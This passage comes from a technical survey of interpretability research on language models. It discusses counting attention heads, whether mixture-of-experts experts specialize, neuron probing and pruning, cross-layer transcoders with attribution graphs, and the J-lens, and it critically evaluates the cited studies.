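2. After that, its attention spreads over the recent tokens and moves off the line break. Once none is left there, the line must be longer than the head can see, so its output suggests a higher count.
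3. It corrects the estimate up or down if the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

The heads make the switch at different distances. As the count rises, each head's output moves back and forth along an almost straight line, but the outputs move at different times and in different directions, so their sum traces a curve. The five heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Adding heads from the second layer, for a total of 11, raises the R² to 0.97.

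Other heads compare the count with the width of earlier lines. Their query and key matrices rotate the curves for count and width so that a count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes these heads attend to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full. One such head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but two more heads with different offsets respond most in other ranges, and the three together distinguish all the distances that matter.

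Gurnee and colleagues used this account to predict a mistake. Some of the heads that attend to line breaks also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the prompt drew their attention away from the line break and disrupted the model's prediction, even though the lines were as long as before. Most of 180 other character pairs had only a moderate effect. The pairs that drew more attention away from the line break also tended to disrupt the prediction more.

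Luger and colleagues don't classify this as attention superposition, because each head makes sense alone. A single counting head gives a crude estimate of the count, and labeling it that way is accurate. In the "keep" example, labels for the single heads would be misleading. The counting heads are good units for explaining how the model computes the count, but it takes all of them together to produce it.

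Other models don't always work this way. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B, using tasks such as tracking indentation or the depth of brackets. They found these curves when the model could compute the quantity from the tokens themselves. When the model had to combine information from several positions or extract it from meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no clear shape. Heads also rotated the curves much more strongly in Qwen3-4B.

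Heads also share jobs other than counting. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, studied six heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small whose attention is spread widely and depends little on what the tokens are. Their combined output is close to a weighted average over the surrounding text. Neurons in the same layer use this summary to detect properties of the text as a whole. One neuron distinguishes British and other Commonwealth spelling from American, responding in opposite ways to words such as "favour" and "favor".

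Kamath and colleagues found another group of heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend from "yellow" to "banana" because the two fit together. If the question says "red", other heads attend to "banana" because the two don't fit. The model seems to use these heads rather than work out the colour first and then compare. The same heads respond to correct and incorrect sums, such as 18+5=23. Strengthening one of these heads reversed the model's answer, and strengthening several had a larger effect. Such a result can make one head look responsible for a judgement to which several normally contribute.

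### The same head on one task and on all text

The choice of text can change what an attention head appears to do. Researchers first named two heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku after a single task each. On a wider range of text, the line-width head had three unrelated jobs. The other head, which Kamath and colleagues had found using multiple-choice questions, probably has one job that is broader than its name suggests.

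In the researchers' example, the model has to choose the year World War II ended. A "correct answer" feature is active at 1945, and the head attends there and copies the letter of that option. When the researchers moved this feature to a different option, the model's answer changed to that option. But on general text, none of the examples in which the head was most active were multiple-choice questions. In those examples, it copied whatever the model had marked as relevant, such as the right label in a sentiment task. The features that mark relevant content in different tasks are almost perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix brings them close together. The head may therefore treat them all as the same thing.

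An autoencoder would divide this head's work among many features, and the examples that activate the head most look like a mixture. Luger and colleagues think the head has a single job, but they aren't certain because they can't yet describe that job precisely enough to test the description on new text.

Attention patterns can also mislead because they show which positions a head attends to, not what information is stored there. Luger and colleagues studied a head that seemed to attend between places and people at random. From "Madrid", for instance, it attended to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, and not to Modrić, who did. They suspected that the head attends to the item that doesn't belong. They tested this on 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, when one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the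 foreign city than to any other city.

In one example that still made no sense, from a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". The researchers found that an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. The later head was therefore comparing two countries, although its attention pattern showed only an unrelated word. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

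## Experts in mixture-of-experts models

An expert is a much larger unit than a neuron. In OLMoE, an open model released in 2024, each expert has 1,024 neurons. Each layer has 64 experts, and the router sends every token through eight of them. The division into experts affects the computation, but how the router sorts tokens determines whether the experts also do different jobs that people can describe.

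If the router in OLMoE uses the experts equally, each one processes one token in eight. Training usually includes a load-balancing penalty that pushes the router towards equal use, because otherwise it tends to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the rest undertrained. Each expert therefore has to process a large share of the model's input, which fits poorly with the division by subject that the word "expert" suggests, with one expert for medicine and another for law.

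### Subjects, tokens or neither

Studies of the early open models disagreed about whether experts specialize by topic. Mixtral's developers saw no obvious link between a text's topic and which of the eight experts in each layer processed it (quoted in Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026, *RouterInterp*). The OpenMoE study found that routing depended mainly on the token itself, regardless of context. OLMoE's developers found that texts from different domains used markedly different experts.

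*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) suggests reasons for the disagreement. Mixtral's experts probably began as copies of a single trained MLP, which would make them more alike, and OpenMoE may not have trained for long enough. The paper also compares which experts OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used for the word "apple" in everyday text and in code. The first layer used mostly the same experts for both, but in later layers the experts differed more.

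Their main argument is that routing follows the geometry of the hidden states, the normalized residual-stream vectors that the router reads. The router computes its scores by multiplying a hidden state h by a matrix P, so for any two tokens

‖P h_i − P h_j‖ ≤ ‖P‖ ‖h_i − h_j‖

Tokens with nearly identical hidden states must therefore get nearly identical scores. Wang and colleagues proved a tighter version of this bound and confirmed the pattern in five models. Tokens with identical scores can still have very different hidden states. For example, if a router uses only the first of two coordinates, (3, 0) and (3, 5) get the same scores. The bound also doesn't guarantee that tokens with similar scores are sent to the same experts. If the last place goes to the higher of two experts scoring 2.00 and 2.01, a tiny change in the hidden state can change which one is chosen.

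This explains why mathematics and news, which produce different hidden states, might use different experts. Experts could still specialize by subject, depending on what the hidden states represent and whether the differences that affect routing match categories people would recognize.

Wang and colleagues ran 60 models' solutions to 30 competition problems through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts that together handled 80% of the tokens. Two solutions to the same problem by different writers shared only about 60% of these experts, roughly the same as two solutions to different problems by the same writer.

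In its late layers, gpt-oss-20b used almost the same experts to read a hard exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. Wang and colleagues suspect that these layers already represent the start of the reply, which is similar for most prompts in this model. The routing diverged once the model began to answer the question, so a study of prompts alone would have missed the difference.

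Other geometric evidence counts against sharp divisions between experts. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) reports that the subspaces associated with different experts overlap heavily in six models. The router's choices still weren't arbitrary, because when the experts already chosen for a token were held fixed, the next one the router selected fitted the token better than the alternatives in all 39 comparisons.

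### Are neurons inside experts cleaner?

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that whole experts are good units, partly because the neurons inside them are less polysemantic than those of dense models, which have one MLP block per layer. They used k-sparse probing, the method that Gurnee and colleagues had applied to the Pythia models. For a concept such as "inside a LaTeX subscript", it works as follows:

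1. Collect 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept.
2. For each neuron j, find the difference between its average activation on the two halves: a_j = |mean(h_j | concept present) − mean(h_j | concept absent)|.
3. Train a linear classifier on the k neurons with the largest differences, and test it on tokens kept out of training.

The researchers scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision (the share of positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of real examples the classifier finds).

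They tested 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 LaTeX structures, 20 features of code and 10 simple text properties, such as containing a digit. They compared six dense models with six mixture-of-experts models. Neurons in experts scored higher than neurons in dense models in all four categories. The gap was largest at k = 1, where a single neuron in an expert often scored almost perfectly.

Size doesn't seem to explain the gap. OLMoE has about 7 billion parameters but uses only 1 billion per token, and it clearly outperformed the dense OLMo-7B, which uses all of its parameters. Scores were also higher with sparser routing. Mixtral, which uses two of its eight experts per token, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses eight of 128. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing itself makes neurons more monosemantic.

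However, the probes for an expert used only tokens that the router had sent to it, while those for dense models used all the tokens. Suppose a neuron responds to both digits and French verbs. If the router sends French text elsewhere, the neuron appears to respond only to digits, even though its weights haven't changed. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a first filter. Including the filter is reasonable when describing what a neuron does in the working model, but the neuron's apparent selectivity is then partly due to the router.

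The filter can also raise scores by changing the mix of examples. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert contain digits, a classifier that always predicts "digit" gets an F1 of 0.95 without using any neuron. Herbst and colleagues balanced their examples before filtering them by expert, and they don't describe rebalancing afterwards.

The way results were selected also favors experts. For each concept, the researchers kept the best result from all layers in a dense model and from all experts in a mixture-of-experts model, which meant 32 candidates in OLMo-7B and 1,024 in OLMoE. With more candidates, the best one is likely to score higher even if the typical neuron is no cleaner. The trend with sparsity has the same problem, since Mixtral has 256 experts and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144.

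Luck could add to this. If Qwen3's router spread the 5,000 tokens evenly, each expert would receive about 310, of which about 80 would be used for the test. With so few test tokens, the measured accuracy of a classifier that is really 90% accurate would typically be off by about three percentage points, and that of the luckiest of thousands of classifiers would be off by much more.

A fairer comparison would also sort the dense model's tokens into many groups and keep the best group. In a post, inneratom-ai reports a related control on two mixture-of-experts models. The experts' neurons looked unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens, but only on the tokens the router had sent them. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard algorithm for grouping similar items, instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective.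 For this reason, inneratom-ai attributes much of their apparent selectivity to the router.

This control doesn't directly refute the probing results, because it measures selectivity for tokens rather than the ability to detect a concept. It also may not apply to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model whose neurons Goodfire found readable, because routing in that model depends much less on what the token is.

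### Superposition in toy experts

There is also a theoretical reason to expect less superposition in experts. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, divided the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues into experts. A router chooses experts for each list of features, and the network adds up their weighted reconstructions. The experts don't share any hidden dimensions, so features that go to different experts can't interfere inside them.

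In a test with 100 features, the researchers compared a dense network of 20 hidden dimensions with networks that split the same 20 among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network stored the most features per dimension. As the number of experts grew, this figure fell towards one, which means little or no superposition. The dense network also reconstructed its input most accurately, but its lead shrank with more experts.

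The share of experts active at once stayed between 20% and 25% in this comparison, so it tests splitting a network more finely rather than routing more sparsely. That share did vary in smaller networks with only one active expert, and those with more experts again showed less superposition.

These results don't predict that single neurons will be readable. Chaudhari and colleagues call a feature "monosemantic" if its direction doesn't overlap with those of other features, even if it runs diagonally across several neurons. As in the original toy networks, nothing makes the features line up with individual neurons.

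The features an expert represented cleanly also depended on the router's initial weights. When the researchers set those weights so that each expert received certain features, the experts tended to give separate directions to the most important of them. With ordinary random weights, 461 of 1,000 experts had no feature to themselves. If real models behave similarly, an expert's specialty may depend partly on random starting weights, and another training run could divide the work differently.

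### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues next tried to describe whole experts. They measured an expert's effect at a token by the size of the vector it adds to the residual stream, g_i(x)‖E_i(x)‖, where g_i is the router's weight for the expert and E_i is the expert's output. They gave a language model 20 passages where the expert had an especially large effect, along with the tokens the expert promoted most, and the model wrote a one-sentence description. A second model then used the description to sort 20 other passages, ten with a large effect from this expert and ten chosen for other experts in the layer.

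They did this for about 1,100 experts in three models. Most descriptions had an F1 above 0.8, and many experts seemed surprisingly specialized.

| Model | Layer | Expert | Apparent job |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 1 | 57 | Completing chemical and biological words, such as those in "-amine" |
| OLMoE | 4 | 3 | Continuing patents and legal citations |
| OLMoE | 14 | 59 | Predicting rules and statistics in role-playing games |
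| OLMoE | 15 | 17 | Closing brackets in LaTeX |
| ERNIE-4.5 | 15 | 0 | Continuing phrases after words such as "and" |
| Qwen3 | 44 | 12 | Listing Iranian provinces, counties and districts |

Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts mostly perform narrow tasks, rather than covering a subject or handling particular tokens. As evidence, they compare each expert with the average for its layer, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the maximum). When they divided the vocabulary into 5,000 groups of related tokens, the tokens the LaTeX expert received scored only 0.065, while those it promoted scored 0.349. With ten broad groups, the promoted tokens scored 0.049. The expert therefore receives many kinds of token but tends to promote a small set, mainly closing brackets.

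But the expert must do more than close brackets. LaTeX makes up far less than one-eighth of ordinary text, so if routing is anything like equal, most of the tokens the expert processes must come from other kinds of text. The description covers only the tokens where the expert's effect is largest. Those may well be the most important ones, but the F1 score doesn't measure how well the description fits the rest.

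The researchers also tested whether the descriptions predict an expert's effect on the output. For 30 experts in OLMoE, they wrote sentences with a word that should trigger the expert and a later word that it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the second "the" should help predict "room". In most cases, the expert was the largest contributor in its layer to the target word, or among the top eight. For sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time.

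The router consistently chose the expert on the matching sentences, so the descriptions predict something about routing. Otherwise, the figures show less than they seem to. OLMoE uses only eight experts per token, so ranking in the top eight shows little more than that the router chose the expert, and a randomly chosen expert would also be outside the top eight 87.5% of the time. The researchers call the test causal, but they estimated each expert's direct contribution to the scores without removing the expert.

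Lasy and colleagues tested the same labelling method under stricter conditions. They drew positive examples from all the text an expert receives, rather than from the passages where it has the largest effect. These examples made up 15% of the test instead of half. They also told the scoring model to reject matches based on a token alone. The average F1 was 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 for OLMoE. In OLMoE, listing the 100 tokens that an expert receives most often scored higher, at 0.34.

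The change in proportions accounts for part of the drop. Always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 0.67 when half the examples are positive, but only 0.26 when 15% are. In OLMoE, the labels still did only slightly better than always answering "yes", and 19% of them scored zero because they were too narrow.

Lasy and colleagues think most experts combine many unrelated specialties. One expert, for example, was active for both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs". For each expert, they found the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would choose it, then sorted descriptions of these features into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert covered one subject, all 20 should fall into one group. On average, they fell into about 11, while randomly sorted features would fall into nearly 17. An expert's features are more closely related than they would be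 by chance, but still very mixed.

They suggest that this arrangement reduces interference, since features that rarely occur together can safely share an expert. Load balancing could have the same effect. If a training batch contains mostly text on one subject, the router has to divide that subject among many experts to use them equally.

Descriptions that combined 45 features per expert raised the F1 score to 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE. This supports the paper's account, but even these longer descriptions leave much of the routing unexplained.

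### Neurons for one subject in many experts

In November 2026, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for specialization among the neurons inside experts. They gave neuron i the following importance for a collection of text D:

I_i(D) = ‖w_i‖ √( Σ_t [p(t) a_i(t)]² )

Here a_i(t) is the neuron's activation at token t, and p(t) is the router's weight for its expert, or zero if the router didn't choose that expert. w_i is the vector the neuron adds to the expert's output per unit of activation. An activation of 4 in an expert with weight 0.25 therefore counts as much as an activation of 1 in an expert with weight 1.

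The researchers applied this measure to six models, using chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. All but code came in two formats, ordinary text and multiple-choice questions, which made nine groups. In each layer, they selected the most important 6.25% of neurons for each group. When they used two separate samples from the same group, 58–74% of the selected neurons were the same, depending on the model. For samples from different groups, the overlap was only 15–24%, while random selection would give about 6%.

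Routing alone could produce some of this agreement, because the neurons selected for two samples of code may come from the same experts. To check this, Zhou and colleagues calculated the overlap expected if the same number of neurons were drawn at random from each expert. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the expected overlap was 38%, but the real overlap was 66%. The agreement therefore reflects which neurons matter within the experts, as well as which experts are used.

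Groups such as "code neurons" or "medicine neurons" also partly reflect the format of the text. Ordinary text and multiple-choice questions on the same subject shared only 35% of their selected neurons on average. Subject still mattered, because when the researchers compared texts in a single format, the overlap was at least 40 percentage points higher within a subject than between subjects.

They then asked how the neurons were distributed among experts. For each group, they took the neurons selected for that group alone and measured its enrichment in each expert:

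enrichment = (group's share of such neurons in the expert) / (group's share of such neurons in the layer)

If 10% of these neurons in the layer belong to the code group, but 30% of those in one expert do, that expert has an enrichment of 3 for code. The other 70% of these neurons in the expert belong to other groups.

On average, 13–23% of experts were significantly enriched for a given group, but they held 66–83% of the neurons selected for that group alone. The router also tended to select these experts more often for the matching text than for other text. The median correlation between an expert's enrichment and the router's preference for it ranged from 0.37 to 0.67 across the six models. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the enriched experts received 40% of their own group's routing assignments and 14% of the other groups' assignments. In Qwen1.5, the shares were much closer, at 27% and 23%.

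Part of this correlation is built into the measure, because a neuron gains importance whenever its expert receives more tokens. After Zhou and colleagues corrected for the number of tokens, the correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.38.

The findings partly reconcile the two sides. An expert can receive more code than other experts while also holding important neurons for medicine and Chinese. A study that compares average routing by subject will therefore find a preference, even though there are no clean boundaries between subjects for other studies to find.

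The researchers repeated the comparison using only the 6 to 11 kinds of token that appeared in every sample. In OLMoE, this doubled the overlap between different groups from 24% to 48%, so some of what the groups share comes from common tokens. But every model kept at least 74% of the original gap between same-group and different-group overlap, so the same token can use different neurons in different contexts.

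This analysis can't show whether experts perform tasks as narrow as closing brackets, because its groups are too broad. Its importance score also measures the size of a neuron's contribution without showing what the contribution does. In one ablation, Zhou and colleagues removed the 10% of neurons most important for multiple-choice chat questions. Qwen3's accuracy on WinoGrande, a commonsense test with two possible answers, fell from 70% to 49%, about the level of guessing. Removing the same number of the least important neurons left it at 72%. The comparison shows that the selected neurons matter for this test, but not that they matter only for chat.

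Tracking experts can also hide changes among their neurons during training. Between neighbouring checkpoints of OLMoE's pretraining, the ranking of experts by importance had a median correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.94 for neurons. The small changes in the neuron rankings added up, and the rankings at the first and last checkpoints had a correlation of only 0.34. Neurons reorganized even when the routing barely changed, so a stable routing pattern early in training, which the OpenMoE study reported, doesn't mean that the experts have settled into their final functions.

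### Removing neurons or whole experts

Zhou and colleagues used their importance scores to make models smaller. One version of their method adds up a neuron's scores across subjects. Another divides each score by the layer's total for that subject and keeps the neuron's highest result, which protects neurons that matter for only one subject. Both versions can remove neurons from any expert.

Under the first version, removing a quarter of the experts' neurons left the six models with 91–98% of their original performance. Removing half of the neurons reduced memory use by 36–43%. Four models then kept 83–88% of their original performance, but GLM-4.7-Flash kept only 66% and Qwen3-30B-A3B only 61%.

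Neuron pruning had mixed results when compared with REAP, a method that removes whole experts. The table shows average scores on 11 tests, using the better version of neuron pruning in each case.

| Model | Share kept | Original | Neurons removed | Whole experts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 75% | 74.7 | 71.9 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50% | 78.5 | 52.7 | 60.8 |

These are only two cases, and they differ in both the model and the amount removed, so they don't show when each unit works better. Removing experts preserved writing and programming but hurt question answering, while removing neurons from Qwen3 did the reverse.

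The text used to score the neurons also mattered. Scoring Qwen3's neurons on text from generation tasks alone, instead of the original mixture, raised the model's score on a set of short programming problems from 4% to 67%. Its overall performance rose from 61% to 70% of the original model's, still below the 77% it kept when REAP removed whole experts.

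## Features that span layers

Several layers can each write part of a feature to the residual stream, so a layer is not necessarily a separate step that computes its own result and passes it to the next layer. Researchers first tested whether layers are separate steps by removing layers from trained networks or changing their order.

### Removing and reordering layers

In 2016, Andreas Veit and co-authors deleted single layers from image classifiers. In VGG, where each layer receives only the previous layer's output, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance. In residual networks, which add each block's output to a running sum as transformers do, deleting most single blocks made little difference. Shuffling more of the blocks raised the error gradually.

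Language models turned out to be similar. In 2024, Vedang Lad, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72–95% of their accuracy at predicting the next token, though they did very badly without the first layer. The researchers proposed that the models work in four stages, each covering several layers: combining tokens into words and phrases, building features, turning these into predictions, and sharpening the predictions.

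*Transformer Layers as Painters*, also from 2024, ran the middle layers of Llama 2 in reverse order, or all at once on the same input. Performance fell gradually, and more on mathematics than on tasks that depend less on order. Replacing all the middle layers with copies of one of them did much more damage. The middle layers can therefore process each other's output in an unusual order, but they don't all do the same thing.

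These results make a run of neighbouring layers a better candidate for a stage than a single layer, but they don't show how a model builds any particular feature.

### Carried forward or built in instalments

Suppose a researcher finds a "Texas" direction in the residual stream after layers 5, 6 and 7. It could have got there in at least three ways.

| How the feature arises | Added by layers 5, 6 and 7 | Amount in the stream after each | Amount if layer 5 adds nothing |
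|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 computes it and the stream carries it | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Each layer computes part of it | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.7, 1 | 0, 0.3, 0.6 |
| Layer 5 starts it and each later layer doubles it | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

A classifier that only detects "Texas" would succeed at all three layers in every row. Looking at what each layer adds shows whether a single layer produced the feature. If several layers contributed, they may have done so independently, or each may have read the feature and written more of it, which is amplification. To tell these apart, the researcher has to remove the early contribution and see whether the later layers still make theirs.

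The distinction affects which unit to study. Layer 5 is the one to study if the residual stream only carries the feature onward, but if several layers each compute part of the feature, no single layer contains it. Amplification is an intermediate case, because the layers perform separate steps but each step adds more of the same feature.

The six neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose a word starting with a vowel after "an" each seem to contribute part of the same effect. They are in six different layers, and removing any one of them made almost no difference.

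### Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders

An ordinary sparse autoencoder works on one layer at a time. If the stream carries "Texas" through ten layers, ten autoencoders may each learn a "Texas" feature, and someone has to notice that these are the same. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in 2024 partly to avoid this duplication. A crosscoder reads the stream at several layers and uses one list of feature activations, f, to approximate all of them:

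f = ReLU(Σ_ℓ E_ℓ x_ℓ + b)

x̂_ℓ = D_ℓ f + b_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the stream at layer ℓ, and E_ℓ and D_ℓ are learned matrices. Each feature has one activation but a separate direction for every layer, so it can represent a concept whose direction changes from layer to layer.

However, a crosscoder feature can use information from layer 10 to reconstruct layer 5, which the model itself can't do. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore used a cross-layer transcoder, which respects the order of the layers. It approximates the MLP outputs instead of the stream, so it describes what the MLP blocks add. A feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

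a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} D_{k→ℓ} a_k

The JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves higher values unchanged. The vector a_ℓ lists the activations of the features that read at layer ℓ, and ŷ_ℓ approximates the MLP output there. The matrix D_{k→ℓ} contains the output vectors that features reading at layer k write at layer ℓ. In an 18-layer model, a feature that reads at layer 3 has up to 16 output vectors, and its single activation scales all of them.

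Some of the features wrote mainly to one or a few layers, some wrote strongly all the way to the last layer, and most fell somewhere between.

### How well the replacement works

Ameisen and colleagues trained these transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then ran the 18-layer model with the transcoder in place of its MLP blocks. The largest version, with 10 million features, chose the same next token as the original model on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The set excluded easy prompts, keeping only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Even so, the replacement is a rough copy, because small errors in one layer change the input to the next and accumulate.

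To explain how the model responds to a particular prompt, they freeze the copy's attention patterns and normalization at the original model's values, and add back whatever the transcoder got wrong at each layer. This makes the copy's outputs match the model's exactly, but it would do so for any transcoder, so the match isn't evidence that the copy works in the same way as the model.

What remains is linear between one feature and the next. The researchers can therefore draw an attribution graph, in which the edge from feature s to feature t is

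A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t}

with w_{s→t} the combined weight of the paths from s to t that pass through no other feature. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by only 20%. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows which information moves between tokens but not why the heads attend where they do.

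Cross-layer features shorten the paths through these graphs. For one prompt, an analogy between capital cities, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder. On another prompt, the share of influence that passed from input to output through features alone, with no error terms, rose from 37% to 61%.

Much of that second improvement may be a consequence of the first. For the same prompt, the researchers also measured how much of the input to the important nodes came from features rather than errors. The shares were similar, at 80% for cross-layer transcoders and 78% for single-layer ones. If features supply about 80% of the input at every step, a path of 2.3 steps keeps roughly 60% of the influence and a path of 3.7 steps keeps 44%. Shorter paths would therefore lose less influence whether or not they describe the model better.

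### The original Dallas graph

In a companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could have memorized the link between this prompt and its answer, or it could first work out that the state is Texas and then recall its capital.

In the graph's two-step route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. Features for "capital" activate others that promote the name of a capital, and these combine with the "Texas" features to activate "say Austin". The graph also has a direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut as well.

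Interventions in the original model supported the two-step route. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, while suppressing "capital" produced the opposite pattern. The researchers then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". When they substituted features for Georgia, it answered "Atlanta", and with features for the Byzantine Empire it answered "Constantinople".

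"Texas" in this graph is a group of features. The researchers grouped features by hand when the features seemed to play the same role on the prompt, and Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that could produce all the groupings they needed. The groups sometimes included polysemantic features. In a graph about Michael Jordan's sport, for example, one feature in the "Michael Jordan" group responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan.

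Arora and colleagues later found similar groups among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. A neuron writes only in its own layer, so the intermediate "Texas" step doesn't depend on using features that can write to many layers. However, Arora and colleagues studied a different model, and they also grouped its neurons by hand.

### When a tool merges separate steps

A method that lets one feature write to many layers can merge steps that the model performs separately. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the single-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven steps of "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them all to features at layer 1.

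This makes the graph easier to read. It also removes the risk that single-layer transcoders will miss one link in a seven-link chain, which would stop the researcher from tracing the path any further back. But the merged graph no longer shows whether the model amplified "Copenhagen" step by step. In the single-layer graph, "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features also reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model really works this way, their graph is unfaithful to it.

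The training penalty encourages such merging. For each feature it adds

λ tanh(c ‖D‖ a)

where a is the feature's activation, D joins all its output vectors into one long vector, and λ and c are constants. Suppose that three layers each write a vector of length one, and c times the activation is 2. Three separate features cost 3 × tanh(2), or about 2.9λ. A single feature that writes all three vectors has a D of length √3 and costs tanh(3.46), or about 1.0λ. The transcoder saves nearly two-thirds of the penalty by merging them, even if the model computes each vector separately.

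One feature can replace its copies in later layers only if its early activation predicts what those layers will write. A "Copenhagen" feature at layer 1 can replace later "Copenhagen" features, but it can't include information that attention heads bring in afterwards from other tokens. This may be why some sequences of features still span several layers. When the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the "Analytics" features act mainly through separate "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" features in layer 13 and later.

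Single-layer transcoders have the opposite bias. They have to represent a feature again at every layer that writes it, so they can make independent contributions to the feature look like a chain. The true number of steps could be nearer 2.3, nearer 3.7 or outside that range, and comparing the two graphs won't show which.

Interventions give better evidence because they take place in the original model. Across pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier feature on the later one, so the graphs predict many effects correctly. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same change to the exact copy and the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers.

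A more specific test for the "Copenhagen" chain would remove the first layer's contribution from the original model and measure what the later MLP blocks add. If they no longer add "Copenhagen", the model amplifies it in steps, and the single feature hides those steps.

### Moving a neuron's output to another layer

Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders give a feature a separate vector for every layer it writes to. If a concept keeps the same direction throughout the model, these separate vectors are largely unnecessary. Shone and Dunlap tested this in November 2026 by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

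They call this writing in an approximately fixed basis. A fixed basis differs from a privileged one, because the stream's axes can be arbitrary and still be the same from layer to layer. If the axes stay the same, a vector that means "John" in layer 28 should mean much the same in layer 20.

The residual stream may account for part of the result. Suppose an experimenter adds the output of a layer 20 neuron at layer 12 instead. The stream carries the vector to layer 20, where it can have its usual effect even if no block in between uses it. If the experimenter adds it at layer 25, the remaining blocks receive it much as they normally would. An unchanged effect therefore shows that the extra blocks don't turn the vector into something else and that the skipped ones weren't essential. It is weaker evidence that layer 12 would use that direction for "John". Comparing the output vectors of neurons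 in different layers that promote the same word would help separate these possibilities.

### What the J-lens can read

The J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to interpret neurons' outputs, comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It can also read a whole stream vector h from layer ℓ:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

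The J-lens replaces all the remaining layers with the averaged matrix J_ℓ. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, the J-lens becomes the logit lens.

In an example on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models, a Qwen model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. It answers correctly without writing out any reasoning. In the middle of the model, the top entry in the J-lens is "spiders", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer.

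The lens's output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model, and in the last few layers it becomes a prediction of the next token. Barez and colleagues put the most informative range in Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. They also note that a lens limited to single tokens can be ambiguous, since "photo" might stand for photoperiodism or many other words.

These limits fit a model that has a few broad stages. *J-space, open models* compared the J-lens directions for 4,096 common tokens between every pair of layers in Qwen3-1.7B. The layers formed three blocks: one near the input, a long one in the middle and a small one near the output. The result is preliminary, because Elie, who wrote the post, says he isn't an expert and left most of the experiments and writing to an AI model. The similarity measure also compares only how the directions within each layer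 relate to one another, so two layers would get a perfect score even if one layer's directions were a rotated copy of the other's. The blocks are therefore evidence for broad stages, but not much evidence about whether layers share the same axes.

### The lens fails on GPT-2

The J-lens is supposed to improve on the logit lens by correcting for changes between layers, but an independent test on two GPT-2 models found no such improvement. The test measured how well each lens recovered the token the model would predict next. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 medium it did better at one of 23 layers, but the two lenses' median ranks for the correct token there were 220 and 221 on one reading of the scores, a difference too small to matter.

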